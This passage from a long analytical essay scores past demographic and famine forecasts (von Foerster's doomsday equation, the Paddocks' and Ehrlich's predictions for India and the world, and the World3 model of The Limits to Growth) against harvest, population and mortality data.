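Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot answered in April 1962 with *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. The 1960 paper contains both projections and forecasts, which is why readers still disagree about it.

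They disagreed again when the date came. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong" but credited von Foerster with seeing that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. *Science* itself published a reassessment by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credited the 1960 paper with an innovative model and early successes before describing its failure, but missed that the paper was tongue-in-cheek.

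Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in one account that its point was that the past cannot predict a system that adapts, and in another that humanity should curb population growth before the planet's limits do. The second account is much closer to the text, and the authors' pleasure at how well their curve fitted past data is hard to reconcile with the first.

### The same loop with AI in it

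In *1960*, Alexander (2019) applies von Foerster's reasoning to the economy, crediting most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that for most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output, so the world economy took less and less time to double. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking because extra output no longer produced extra people. Machines had replaced some of the missing labour, but "tractors can't invent things". An AI that could do research would restore the loop, because money would buy more AI researchers and their discoveries would make more money. Growth would then accelerate again until it met some other bottleneck. The evidence for the break in economic growth is thin. Alexander's graph plots dates by their distance from 2020, and when a reader redrew it with 2050 or 2100, a straight line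 passed close to the latest points, making the 1960 break look much less sharp. The break in population growth and the proposed mechanism do not depend on that graph, but population figures cannot show whether AI research would speed up growth in this way.

### Scoring the formula

The paper's subtitle makes the claim conditional on growth continuing as before. Growth did not continue that way, so the claim should not count as a failed forecast, and under Metaculus's rule for conditional questions it would not be scored. The paper deserves little credit for this, because its conclusion follows almost entirely from assuming that population stays on the curve.

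A critic can fairly ignore the subtitle and judge the paper by its remark about predicting doomsday to within ten years. That forecast has already failed. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the end of the margin of error, and the other constants are left alone, the formula gives 33 billion people today. The paper's warning did not avert doomsday either. Growth stopped accelerating within a decade of publication, and births fell in countries where hardly anyone can have heard of the paper.

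The argument for birth control has held up better than the formula, and it doesn't depend on the formula or a date. Growth of that kind had to stop, through more deaths or fewer births, and fewer births were preferable. Births did fall, and the worldwide average is now very near the authors' target. But they wrongly expected control to be extraordinarily difficult and to get harder with every year of delay. Most couples limited their families without any worldwide mechanism, although some governments pressed them to.

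The paper's one confident forecast about food was that there would be enough, and deaths from famine fell steeply over the period it covered. People who list the paper among failed predictions of famine have misread it.

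## The forecasts that India would starve in the 1970s

Von Foerster expected technology to keep the world fed until about 2020. William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired American diplomat, were much less hopeful. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), they argued that populations in poor countries were growing very fast while farming there stagnated, so that several of these countries would run short of food by 1975 and be unable to pay for imports. They expected only the United States to have much wheat to give away, and not enough for all of these countries. The brothers knew that farmers could grow more food and that birth rates could fall, but according to *Threat of Famine*, an October 1968 review from the World Socialist Movement, they saw no prospect of either happening in time.

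They proposed that the United States apply triage to hungry countries, as army doctors do to the wounded, and feed only those that food aid could save. According to The PorPor Books Blog, they considered India, Egypt and Haiti beyond saving and thought the Gambia and Libya could manage without immediate aid. American food would go to countries such as Pakistan and Tunisia.

Ehrlich opens *The Population Bomb* with a taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum in 1966 that taught him "the feel of overpopulation". Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* points out that Delhi then had about 2.8 million people and Paris about 8 million, and that Delhi was growing mainly because migrants came looking for work. The taxi ride was poor evidence about India's food supply, but Ehrlich also made a claim about food that we can check. He wrote that he didn't see how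 India "could possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980".

### The harvests behind the forecasts

Indian farmers harvested 82.0 million tonnes of grain in 1960–61 and 80.6 million in 1963–64, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Agricultural Production* (2016), which counts pulses such as lentils and chickpeas as grain. Over those three years the population grew by about 30 million. The 1964–65 harvest was a record 89.4 million tonnes, but the monsoon failed in each of the next two years, and the harvests fell to 72.4 and 74.2 million.

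Imports filled part of the gap. The Indian government table *Net Availability of Cereals and Pulses*, from the Economic Survey, puts net cereal imports at 3.5 million tonnes in 1961 and 10.3 million in 1966, when they made up about a sixth of the country's supply. Even so, the grain available per person fell from 480 grams a day in 1965 to 401 in 1967. The population was growing by about 11 million, or 2.2 per cent, a year.

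These figures make Ehrlich's conclusion understandable. In 1964, a fairly ordinary year, India had about 165 kilograms of grain per person. At that rate, another 200 million people would need 33 million tonnes a year. About an eighth of the harvest goes to seed, animal feed and waste, so it would have to grow by about 38 million tonnes to feed them, and by more if India was to stop importing grain. But between 1960–61 and 1964–65 the harvest had grown by only 1.8 million tonnes a year. Thirteen more years at that pace would add 24 million tonnes.

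A forecaster who looked further back would have been less gloomy. Between 1951 and 1965 the harvest grew by almost 2.5 million tonnes a year. Thirteen more years of that growth would add about 32 million tonnes, enough to feed 170 million people on the 1964 ration. India's population grew by 171 million between 1967 and 1980. This calculation is somewhat generous, because it measures growth from a poor harvest to a record one. Still, the Paddocks were wrong to suppose that Indian farming had been static. In *Water and Agricultural Transformation in India*, Shah, Vijayshankar and Harris (2021) call it a myth that farming stagnated in the two decades after independence.

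### Bihar and the American wheat

The drought caused the most alarm in Bihar, a poor state in the north-east. American newspapers announced a famine there in 1966, and Indira Gandhi's government invoked the famine codes, British-era rules for organising relief. In a 2019 paper in *Myths About the Green Revolution*, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone disputes that there was a famine. Reporters looked for starving peasants but found none, and demographers later found little evidence of extra deaths. Stone accepts that the year was hard for Bihar's poor, but he attributes this mainly to lost wages, because there was little farm work after the jute and sugar cane failed.

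No one disputes that India depended on foreign grain. The United States had been sending it surplus wheat on easy terms since the 1950s, under a law known as PL-480. Shah and colleagues report that imports supplied 90 per cent of the food the Indian government distributed between 1956 and 1960, and 75 per cent between 1961 and 1965. According to The Globalist, when a reporter asked an Indian official about the country's grain stocks, he answered that they were "in the grain elevators in Kansas". President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers worried, much as the Paddocks did, that India's needs would eventually exceed what America could supply.

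Johnson therefore refused to promise wheat more than a month ahead, a policy officials called the short tether. He wanted India to invest more in farming and resented its criticism of the Vietnam War. In February 1966 he told his agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, that any agreement must not be "a one-way deal" (Miller Center, *No "One-Way Deal"*). By the end of March his officials were announcing $1 billion of food aid over 18 months (briefing, The American Presidency Project, 1966).

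But in November Johnson slowed the shipments again. Freeman had sent him a memorandum that listed India's broken promises on investment and fertiliser and then recommended sending more grain. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a State Department summary of Johnson's telephone calls, he said these were the best arguments he had ever seen for refusing, and told Freeman to go slowly until Congress returned. In December, after two teams from Congress had reported on India's needs, Johnson released 900,000 tons (India Before 91, 1966).

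Indian leaders found this humiliating. ThePrint's *Hungry India, a nawabi US President, 'Mexican blood'* reports that Lal Bahadur Shastri, the prime minister before Gandhi, had asked Indians to skip a meal on Mondays, and that Gandhi said after a call with Johnson that she never wanted the country to have to beg for food again.

### How farmers grew more grain

India's traditional wheat was tall. When farmers added nitrogen fertiliser, its heads of grain grew so heavy that the stems fell over, which spoiled much of the crop. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed wheat with short stems that stayed upright. He grew one crop each winter in the northern desert and another each summer in the central mountains, and kept the plants that did well in both places. This selected for wheat whose growth did not depend on the length of the day, so it could also thrive in India.

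Borlaug and an Indian geneticist, M. S. Swaminathan, began multiplying the Mexican seed in northern India around when the drought started. The government bought another 18,000 tonnes from Mexico in 1966, and farmers planted it on a large scale in the autumn of 1967. But Stone cites research that found Borlaug's main varieties yielded more than the tall Indian ones only where farmers applied at least 80 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare.

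Heavily fertilised wheat also needs reliable water, and in northern India it grows through the dry winter. Canals already watered parts of Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh, but a farmer with a tube well (a narrow pipe sunk into the groundwater, with a pump attached) could irrigate whenever the crop needed it. In 1965 a World Bank mission persuaded India to rely on private tube wells, and the state funded loans, subsidies and rural electricity to run the pumps. By 1969 almost 250,000 of these wells were operating. Whether a farmer adopted the new seed and used more fertiliser depended largely on having a tube well.

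Farmers who spent this much on a crop needed to know they could sell it. A large harvest normally lowers the price, so those who borrowed to grow more might have ended up poorer. In 1965 the government set up a commission to recommend minimum prices and the Food Corporation of India to buy grain. Government purchases rose from 0.5 million tonnes in 1961 to 8.9 million in 1971 and 13.0 million in 1981, according to Economic Survey's *Net Availability, Procurement and Public Distribution of Foodgrains*. These purchases supported the price and built up a reserve. Credit became easier to get after the government nationalised 14 banks in 1969. Shah and colleagues note that commercial banks served fewer than 1 per cent of villages before then.

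Fertiliser use rose from 0.3 million tonnes in 1960–61 to 2.3 million in 1970–71 and 5.5 million in 1980–81. Short-stemmed rice spread too, though rice output grew fastest after tube wells reached rice farms in the mid-1970s.

The table's harvest figures come from the Reserve Bank of India, and those for population, trade and supply per person come from the Economic Survey. The last three columns refer to the calendar year in which the harvest year ended. A minus sign means India exported more cereals than it imported.

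| Harvest year | Wheat (million tonnes) | All grain (million tonnes) | Population (millions) | Net cereal imports (million tonnes) | Grain per person (grams a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 12.3 | 89.4 | 483 | 7.4 | 480 |
| 1965–66 | 10.4 | 72.4 | 493 | 10.3 | 408 |
| 1966–67 | 11.4 | 74.2 | 504 | 8.7 | 401 |
| 1967–68 | 16.5 | 95.1 | 515 | 5.7 | 460 |
| 1970–71 | 23.8 | 108.4 | 551 | 2.0 | 469 |
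| 1972–73 | 24.7 | 97.0 | 577 | 3.6 | 422 |
| 1974–75 | 24.1 | 99.8 | 604 | 7.5 | 406 |
| 1978–79 | 35.5 | 131.9 | 660 | −0.3 | 477 |
| 1979–80 | 31.8 | 109.7 | 675 | −0.5 | 410 |
| 1980–81 | 36.3 | 129.6 | 689 | 0.5 | 455 |

Wheat output almost tripled between 1964–65 and 1980–81, but total grain output rose by 45 per cent and population by 43 per cent. Indians had about as much grain each at the end of the 1970s as in 1965, but by then their own farmers grew nearly all of it.

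Progress was also uneven. In 1975, the year for which the Paddocks had predicted famine, India had less grain per person than in 1966 and was importing 7.5 million tonnes. Other writers were still arguing for triage. Robert McNamara, the head of the World Bank, attacked the idea in a television interview that March. He said that the world could still grow more food in the countries that needed it and that "the lifeboat is not full". Part of the interview is preserved in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

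Ehrlich's forecast was for 1980, which was a harder test because the monsoon failed in 1979 and the harvest fell by 17 per cent, nearly as steep a drop as in 1965. Grain per person was about as low as in 1966, but this time India took 5.8 million tonnes of cereals from government stocks and exported slightly more than it imported. Its population had grown by 160 million since his book came out, less than the 200 million he wrote of. The increase passed 200 million in 1983, when the grain supply was 437 grams per person a day, well above the 1967 level.

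### The famines that did happen

A severe drought in Maharashtra, a state in western India, ended in 1973. Estimates of the extra deaths range from almost none to about 130,000, the figure in a widely used list of famines by the economist Stephen Devereux. Econlib reports that the historian Cormac Ó Gráda puts the toll for all of India in 1972–73 at about 100,000.

The famine in Bangladesh in 1974 was much worse. The government counted 26,000 deaths, while the economist Mohiuddin Alamgir estimated about 1.5 million, including people who died in the aftermath. The estimates differ partly because officials counted only deaths in relief kitchens and other places they supervised, and most people in a famine die elsewhere, of disease. The higher figure would make this one of the worst famines of the decade, and the famine came a year before the Paddocks had predicted. But in 1967 Bangladesh was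 still part of Pakistan, which the Paddocks thought American food could save.

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the Indian economist Amartya Sen explained how people can starve when a country has enough food. He used the term "entitlement" for the food a family can grow, buy or claim from the state. Landless labourers have only their work to sell. If a flood destroys the crop they expected to tend, they lose their wages, and if the price of rice doubles at the same time, they go hungry however much grain the traders hold. Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply during the famine of 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. During Bangladesh's famine of 1974, food per person was higher than in the years on either side, but floods had put labourers out of work and the price of rice had soared.

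On this theory, a government can prevent famine without replacing the lost harvest, by giving people wages to buy food with. Maharashtra's government did this, employing nearly five million people at the peak on roads, reservoirs and other public works. Traders brought in grain because people could pay for it.

Sen also argued that ministers who face elections, an opposition and a free press have strong political reasons to prevent a famine, which colonial officials in 1943 and China's leaders in 1959–61 lacked. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence. Bangladesh fits this explanation less well, because it had an elected parliament during its 1974 famine and turned to one-party rule only the following year. Foreign politics also contributed to that famine. The United States had held up food aid because Bangladesh was selling jute to Cuba, and the University of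 Texas' *Food Bungle in Bangladesh* attributes the large increase in American aid in 1975 more to the change of regime than to the famine.

The Paddocks and Ehrlich inferred that less grain per person would mean mass death. Sen's theory weakens that inference, but harvests still matter because relief wages help only if there is food to buy. During the drought of 1965–67, much of that food came from America, and by 1980 it came from India's own stocks.

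### Did the new seeds save India?

Since 2010, several historians have attacked the popular account that Borlaug's wheat arrived just in time to save India from starvation. Stone, who brought their work together, argues that if two years of drought caused no real famine, nobody would have starved once the rains returned. People often credit Borlaug with saving a billion lives, but Stone revises this to a lower number, "like zero", in the same blog post, which GMWatch's *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019) reproduces.

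His argument depends on Bihar's low death toll, but deaths may have stayed low because India imported 19 million tonnes of cereals in 1966 and 1967. Stone replies that American wheat had caused India's dependence on imports, since cheap grain lowered the price Indian farmers received and discouraged them from growing more. Government policy also favoured industry, and farmers switched millions of acres from rice to jute for export. This may well explain why production was low before the drought, but a better price could not have produced a crop that year once the monsoon had failed.

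The historians' evidence on production is stronger. Stone reports calculations by Kapil Subramanian, who compared the years before the drought with those after it so that the poor harvests of 1965–67 would not exaggerate later growth. Grain output had been growing by 2.8 per cent a year, and it slowed to 1.9 per cent during the Green Revolution. Growth in rice output slowed from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent. The harvest of 1967–68 was excellent for nearly every crop, including tea and cotton, which had no new high-yielding seeds. Stone also notes in The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* that India was importing food again by the mid-1970s.

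The size of the slowdown depends on the years compared. From the good harvest of 1964–65 to the good harvest of 1978–79, grain output grew by 2.8 per cent a year, the same rate as before. Measured to 1980–81, it grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Growth did not speed up over either period, so the historians are right that there was no revolution in total output.

The best reply is that farmers could not have kept up the old rate of growth with the same methods. The area under crops grew by about 10 per cent between the early 1950s and the early 1960s, according to figures in Shah and colleagues, but by only 4 per cent over the next fifteen years. A researcher who lived in a Maharashtra village in 1965 makes this argument in *India's Green Revolution* (Institute of Development Studies, 2019). He saw sensible farmers who had little to gain from fertiliser with the seeds and water they had, and new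 land was running out. Without higher yields, he argues, India would have had to plough ever poorer land, as much of Africa has done.

The figures for wheat support him. From 1962–65 to 1980–83, the area under wheat grew by 60 per cent, while the average yield more than doubled, from about 0.8 to 1.8 tonnes per hectare. Some of the added land had previously grown millet or pulses, and India harvested fewer pulses in 1980–81 than in 1964–65, but switching crops cannot explain the doubling of wheat yields.

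Subramanian credits the wheat boom mostly to tube wells rather than seeds, but their effects seem hard to separate. The new wheat outyielded the old only with plenty of fertiliser and water, and the old, taller wheat fell over if farmers gave it that much fertiliser. A well would have raised the old wheat's yield too, but by less.

The researcher in Maharashtra at first feared that the new methods would mainly benefit richer farmers, and several early studies did find a widening gap. He later concluded that the methods had helped the poor by lowering food prices and creating work. Shah and colleagues, who fall between the two camps, accept that fears of starvation were exaggerated but think India's dependence on American grain was dangerous and that the Green Revolution ended it. They also blame the Green Revolution for falling water tables and much of farmers' present distress.

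### A verdict for India

India did not have the famine that the Paddocks and Ehrlich expected. The only large famine in the region by 1975 was in Bangladesh, and the Indian deaths in 1972–73 were about 0.02 per cent of the population, even on the highest estimate. India also managed without the huge and permanent American food aid that the Paddocks thought even the United States could not provide.

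India didn't avoid the predicted famine by slowing its population growth. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* records that Ehrlich had recommended compulsory sterilisation for India, calling it "coercion in a good cause". During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, officials sterilised millions of people, many by force. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports that the population still grew by about 24 per cent between 1971 and 1981.

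Neither book could have prompted the main changes in farming, because the price commission, the Food Corporation, the policy on wells and the first trials of Mexican wheat all date from 1965 or earlier, and the Paddocks' book, the earlier of the two, came out in 1967. Both forecasts for India therefore count as *failed*. Whether earlier warnings of famine influenced those decisions is a separate question.

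People still dispute how much credit Borlaug, Johnson and Indian ministers deserve. The Breakthrough Institute emphasises Indian research bodies, price supports and public grain purchases as well as the new seeds. In *A delayed revolution*, Roy (2007) argues that state aid enabled farmers in some regions to overcome an environmental constraint that had long held back Indian farming. Johnson's admirers credit the pressure he applied, while Stone thinks American policy did much to create the shortage. The two forecasts were wrong on all of these accounts.

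## The worldwide forecasts in The Population Bomb

Ehrlich's pessimism about India was part of a forecast for the whole world. The Conversation reports that his book sold more than 2 million copies and went through 20 reprints by 1971, and that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. People have since repeated his claims in versions that differ from what he printed. For example, the well-known remark that India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980 comes from Raymond Ewell, an American fertiliser expert whom Ehrlich quoted at length and agreed with.

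### What Ehrlich forecast in 1968

The central forecast of *The Population Bomb* is in its first paragraph, where Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", even if crash programmes were started. He added that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Fifth Estate's August 1969 review, *Earth Read-Out*, quotes the same opening, so the wording is not a later addition.

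Ehrlich was less certain in the chapters that follow. He thought the scale of the famines was hard to guess. The existing level of misery would last perhaps two more decades if the optimists were right, but if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised planning on that basis. Someone who read only the first chapter could take this as a probable forecast with a margin of several years, but the prologue gives no margin.

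Ehrlich estimated that at least 3.5 million people starved to death in 1968 and called this a "mere handful" compared with the number who would starve within a decade or so. His forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths in the 1970s means at least 200 million, or 20 million a year. That would have added about 4 deaths per thousand people to a world death rate of about 13 per thousand.

### Scenarios, speeches and later editions

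The book's second chapter contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich introduced as "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, Chinese nuclear devices explode off the West Coast in the 1970s and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. Another ends in a general nuclear war, with cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which he called cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, the Pope approves contraception, and perhaps half a billion people starve before the "die-back" ends around 1985.

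The famines in Ehrlich's scenarios are a forecast. They occur in all three, and he wrote that the scenarios described "the kinds of disasters that *will* occur". He also challenged readers to invent a more hopeful scenario than the third. The disclaimer covers only the details of the stories, such as the wars and the Pope, which are not forecasts.

Two of Ehrlich's most quoted remarks, both repeated by Retro Report, come from outside the book: that 65 million Americans would starve, and that there was a fair chance England would not exist in 2000. The England remark seems to circulate only in later reports, which place it in a London speech but disagree about the year. He reportedly gave even odds, so England's survival is weak evidence against him. Later writers trace the 65 million to an imagined history he wrote for *The Progressive* in 1970, which sets the deaths in the 1980s. If they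 are right, the number belongs with his scenarios, and Retro Report is wrong to attach it to his forecast for the 1970s.

Ehrlich changed the forecast in the revised edition of *The Population Bomb*, which has a 1971 copyright. This edition predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in the 1970s and 1980s", which extended the original deadline by ten years. It also predicted that at least 10 million people would starve in each year of the 1970s, far fewer than the 100 to 200 million a year he had mentioned in 1970. Both editions contain the words "the next nine years will probably tell the story", although three years had passed between them.

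He also had to revise his account of the food supply. In 1968 he wrote that America's vast farm surpluses were gone. In the revised edition, he reported that rich countries had grown large grain surpluses that year, could not sell them, and had deliberately cut production in 1969. He also conceded that the world had just enough calories for everyone if people shared them equally.

### Scoring the claims

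| Claim | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve (1968) | 1970s | Large famines killed roughly 1 to 4 million people |
| The world death rate rises substantially, whatever anyone does (1968) | 1970s, from the context | It fell from about 13 per thousand in 1968 to between 10 and 11 in 1980 |
| Massive famines, if the pessimists are right (1968) | Early 1980s at the latest | Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia had severe famines, but none was near the forecast scale |
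| At least 10 million people starve every year (revised edition) | 1970s | Far too high for famine, but not far off if it includes every child whose death malnutrition made more likely |
| Food production in poor countries keeps falling behind population (1968) | Already under way | Food per person in poor countries rose by about 5 per cent between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and by 14 per cent in the next decade |
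| The United States has little scope to grow much more food (1968) | None | Its maize harvest nearly doubled by 1981 |
| American birth rates rise again (1968) | Soon | They rose until 1970, then fell to a record low by the middle of the decade |
| The United States is "dying of thirst", if water use and population keep growing as before (1968) | 1984 | Water use reached about 400 billion gallons a day, not the 600 billion he expected, so the condition was not met |

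The world death rate is the best single test of the famine forecast because it doesn't require deciding which deaths were due to hunger. Another 20 million deaths a year would have raised the total, whatever cause was recorded.

The famine figures in the next table are rounded sums of historians' estimates for the largest famines. The ranges are wide because the records are poor. Food supply means the food that reached shops and households, including what people then threw away.

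| Decade | Deaths in large famines (millions) | Food supply per person (calories a day) | Deaths from all causes (per thousand people a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 9–20 | | |
| 1930s | 6–14 | | |
| 1940s | 10–20 | | |
| 1950s and 1960s | 17–47 | 2,360 (mid-1960s) | 14 (mid-1960s) |
| 1970s | 1–4 | 2,440 | 11 |
| 1980s | 1–2 | 2,660 | 10 |
| 1990s | 1–4 | 2,800 | 9 |
| 2000s | under 1 to 3 | 2,800–2,900 | 8 |
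| 2010s | about 1 | 2,900 | under 8 |

The figure for the 1990s depends mainly on North Korea, where estimates run from a few hundred thousand deaths to more than 3 million. The figure for the 2000s depends on how many deaths in the Congo's wars count as famine. Even the highest estimates for both decades are far below a forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths.

### Why the worst famines came before the book

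The worst famine of the century, in China in 1959–61, was already over when Ehrlich wrote. Officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports while villagers starved. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million. The Soviet government had also seized grain during the famine of 1932–33, and war contributed to most of the great famines of the 1940s. China now has about twice as many people as in 1960 and far more food per person. A theory that attributes famine to population size can't explain this history.

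Ehrlich put the world population's doubling time at 37 years, or growth of about 1.9 per cent a year, and the population grew at almost exactly that rate between 1968 and 1980. But his forecasts about food and deaths from hunger were wrong.

World cereal harvests have grown about 2.6-fold since 1968, while population has grown 2.3-fold. Ehrlich was largely right that farmers would not find much good new land, but they increased harvests mostly by raising yields on land they already used.

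Medicine reduced the number of deaths that a given food shortage caused. Ehrlich knew that starving people usually die of disease, but he expected hunger to overwhelm the doctors. His example was Costa Rica, where death rates were low and the population was on course to double between 1966 and 1983. He asked how physicians would keep the death rate down when there was not enough food. By 1983 the population had grown by only about 60 per cent because women were having fewer children. The death rate had roughly halved. Vaccines, cleaner water and oral rehydration (a cheap mixture of salt, sugar and water that keeps people with diarrhoea alive) also reduced deaths in other countries.

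Relief also improved. Better roads, faster warnings and international food aid made it easier to reach hungry people when those in power allowed it. The recent famines in Sudan and Gaza happened during wars in which armed forces obstructed food supplies. The decline in famine deaths therefore depends partly on politics and is not guaranteed to last.

### The Ehrlichs' defence

Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, defended it in a 2009 retrospective, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They considered the scenarios a regrettable tactical mistake because critics had treated them as predictions. They admitted that famines had been smaller than they expected and gave most of the credit to the Green Revolution. But they estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968, and they thought the book had been too optimistic about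 the environment.

Their complaint about the scenarios is fair, since Ehrlich had clearly labelled them as scenarios. But it doesn't apply to the famine forecast, which he made in his own voice in the prologue.

The Green Revolution was less of a surprise than they imply in their defence. In 1968 Ehrlich discussed the new wheat and rice over several pages, said they could at least double yields under proper conditions, and reported that farmers had already planted an estimated 16 million acres of them. He discounted them because pests might attack the new varieties and much land did not suit them. Forty years after the book, he told Publishers Weekly that advances such as the Green Revolution had been "more successful than we expected".

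Ehrlich wrote that growing more food could only "delay the day of reckoning" unless population control succeeded, so the idea that better crops could postpone the crisis is in the original text. But he also wrote that hundreds of millions would die in the 1970s despite any such effort. In the revised edition he added that even the experts most involved in the Green Revolution thought it could delay the crisis by a decade or two at the very best, which would have been until about 1990.

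The estimate of 300 million deaths covers about four decades, or roughly 7 million a year, which is below the 10 million a year that Ehrlich gave as a minimum for the 1970s. Most of these deaths came from chronic hunger, which he expected to kill far fewer people than famine. Hunger has also become much less common. He wrote that at least half the world was undernourished or malnourished, whereas the United Nations now counts about one person in twelve as undernourished. His measure included poor diets as well as too little food, but that difference can't account for all of the improvement.

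### Reassessments after his death

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. Obituaries treated him as an important biologist whose best-known forecast had failed. Dorling, writing in *Nature*, credited him with founding the study of co-evolution, in which species shape each other's evolution, but faulted *The Population Bomb* for stressing population growth at the expense of other factors. Kovarik's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026) was more sympathetic and emphasised his belief that scientists have a duty to speak out. In MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich*, Sustainable Population Australia said the "general thrust" of his work was correct, because the world has added 5 billion people and is straining its limits.

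The argument revived on 18 November, when *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published its own tribute. Bolt (2026) drew conservative readers' attention to it in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, and Demsas published a longer reply on 3 December. Demsas says the tribute is mainly about Ehrlich's butterfly research, gives *The Population Bomb* one paragraph, and puts the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She contrasts Ehrlich with Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman, whom the journal had also honoured and whose main results later researchers confirmed. She also objects that the tribute leaves out Ehrlich's support for coercive sterilisation.

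Demsas is right that a scientific journal shouldn't use quotation marks to cast doubt on a failure this clear. But she goes too far in her headline, which says Ehrlich was wrong about everything, and in her claim that he wrote without hedging. In his last chapter, "What if I'm wrong?", he argued that population control would leave people better fed and happier even if the famines never came. The chapter's real weakness is that he acknowledged almost no harm from a false alarm, although he had already accepted compulsion if voluntary methods failed.

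### Separate verdicts on famine and on the planet's limits

The famine deaths that *The Population Bomb* forecast for the 1970s did not occur in that decade, or in the longer period that Ehrlich allowed in the revised edition. The book did not prevent them either, since by his own account the new grains were spreading before it came out.

Ehrlich's undated claim that humanity exceeds what the planet can sustain is hard to score because he kept changing the test. In 1968 he called most rich countries overpopulated because they could not grow enough food for themselves. Japan fails that test simply because it exports cars and imports wheat. The revised edition added rich countries' use of other countries' resources and the waste they produced. In 2023 he told *60 Minutes*, in a remark the MAHB page quotes, that giving everyone an American standard of living would take "five more Earths". That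 claim is as much about consumption as about population. Such estimates usually convert carbon emissions into the area of forest needed to absorb them, so a world that ran on clean energy would need far fewer Earths for the same number of people.

Ehrlich deserves some credit for warning in 1968 that carbon dioxide could alter the climate, though he couldn't tell whether pollution would warm or cool the Earth overall. He traced the problem to "too many people". In *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?* (Prickly Paradigm Press), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the main cause is burning fossil fuels and that population growth is not the major driver. World emissions have nearly tripled since 1968 while emissions per person have risen by only about a quarter, which supports Ehrlich more than she allows. But these are averages, and population grew fastest in countries that emit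 very little per person.

Pollution can also fall while population grows. Ehrlich wrote that Lake Erie had died, but its fish recovered after the United States and Canada limited the phosphorus that fed its algae. Harmful blooms have since returned.

None of this proves that the planet can support today's population indefinitely. Farmers in several major grain regions are pumping groundwater faster than rain replaces it, and most nitrogen fertiliser still comes from fossil fuels. A population can exceed sustainable levels for decades by using up such stocks, so the absence of famine so far does not refute the claim. It remains *unresolved* until it is clear whether farmers can feed the 10 billion people expected later this century without exhausting their water or destabilising the climate.

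## The Limits to Growth and its computer model of the world economy

Ehrlich never explained in much detail how a world that had outgrown its resources would decline. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) tried to work this out with a computer model linking population, industry, food, minerals and pollution. They ran the model a century ahead, and most runs ended in collapse.

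The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, economists, businesspeople and civil servants, commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, had called the club's first meeting in 1968. Its members thought problems such as poverty, pollution and unemployment affected one another too much for governments to solve them one at a time. In 1970 Jay Forrester, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed the club a rough model of the world. The Volkswagen Foundation then paid for an MIT team under Dennis Meadows to develop it into World3. Turner (2008) reports in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that the book sold millions of copies and appeared in 30 languages.

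### How World3 works

World3 tracks five quantities for the world as a whole: population, capital (such as factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Most of them are stocks, which are amounts that grow or shrink through flows. Births add to the stock of people and deaths reduce it, while investment adds machines and wear removes them. Starting from figures for 1900, the computer calculates the flows, adjusts the stocks and repeats the process until it reaches 2100.

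About a hundred causal links connect these quantities. Many form feedback loops, in which a change eventually strengthens or weakens itself. Two self-strengthening loops drive growth. In one, more people have more children, and in the other, more factories can build more factories. Other loops hold growth back. For instance, if population rises and the food supply doesn't, each person eats less and more people die.

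Unlike Malthus, Meadows and colleagues expected birth rates to fall as people grew richer. In their World3 model, higher industrial output per person reduces the number of children parents want, after a delay of a generation or two. Prosperity therefore slows population growth but increases each person's use of minerals.

The model is very coarse. It has one average person, one resource that stands for every metal and fuel, one class of long-lived pollutants, and no countries or prices. Meadows and colleagues had good data for some of the links and guessed others. For example, they had almost no evidence on how worldwide pollution affects life expectancy, so they assumed that ten times the pollution of their day would hardly affect it and that a hundred times would affect it greatly.

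Many effects in the model are delayed. In a separate calculation for the insecticide DDT, the team assumed that the world began to reduce DDT use in 1970 and stopped by 2000. The amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. Population can also keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only two children, because so many young people have yet to become parents.

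### How a late signal leads to overshoot

Overshoot means growing past a level that can last. It can happen in World3 because mining needs little industrial capital until much of the ore is gone. Mining takes 5 per cent of industrial capital while more than about half of the resource remains. According to Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), the share rises to 50 per cent when 30 per cent of the resource is left, and to 60 per cent when a quarter is left.

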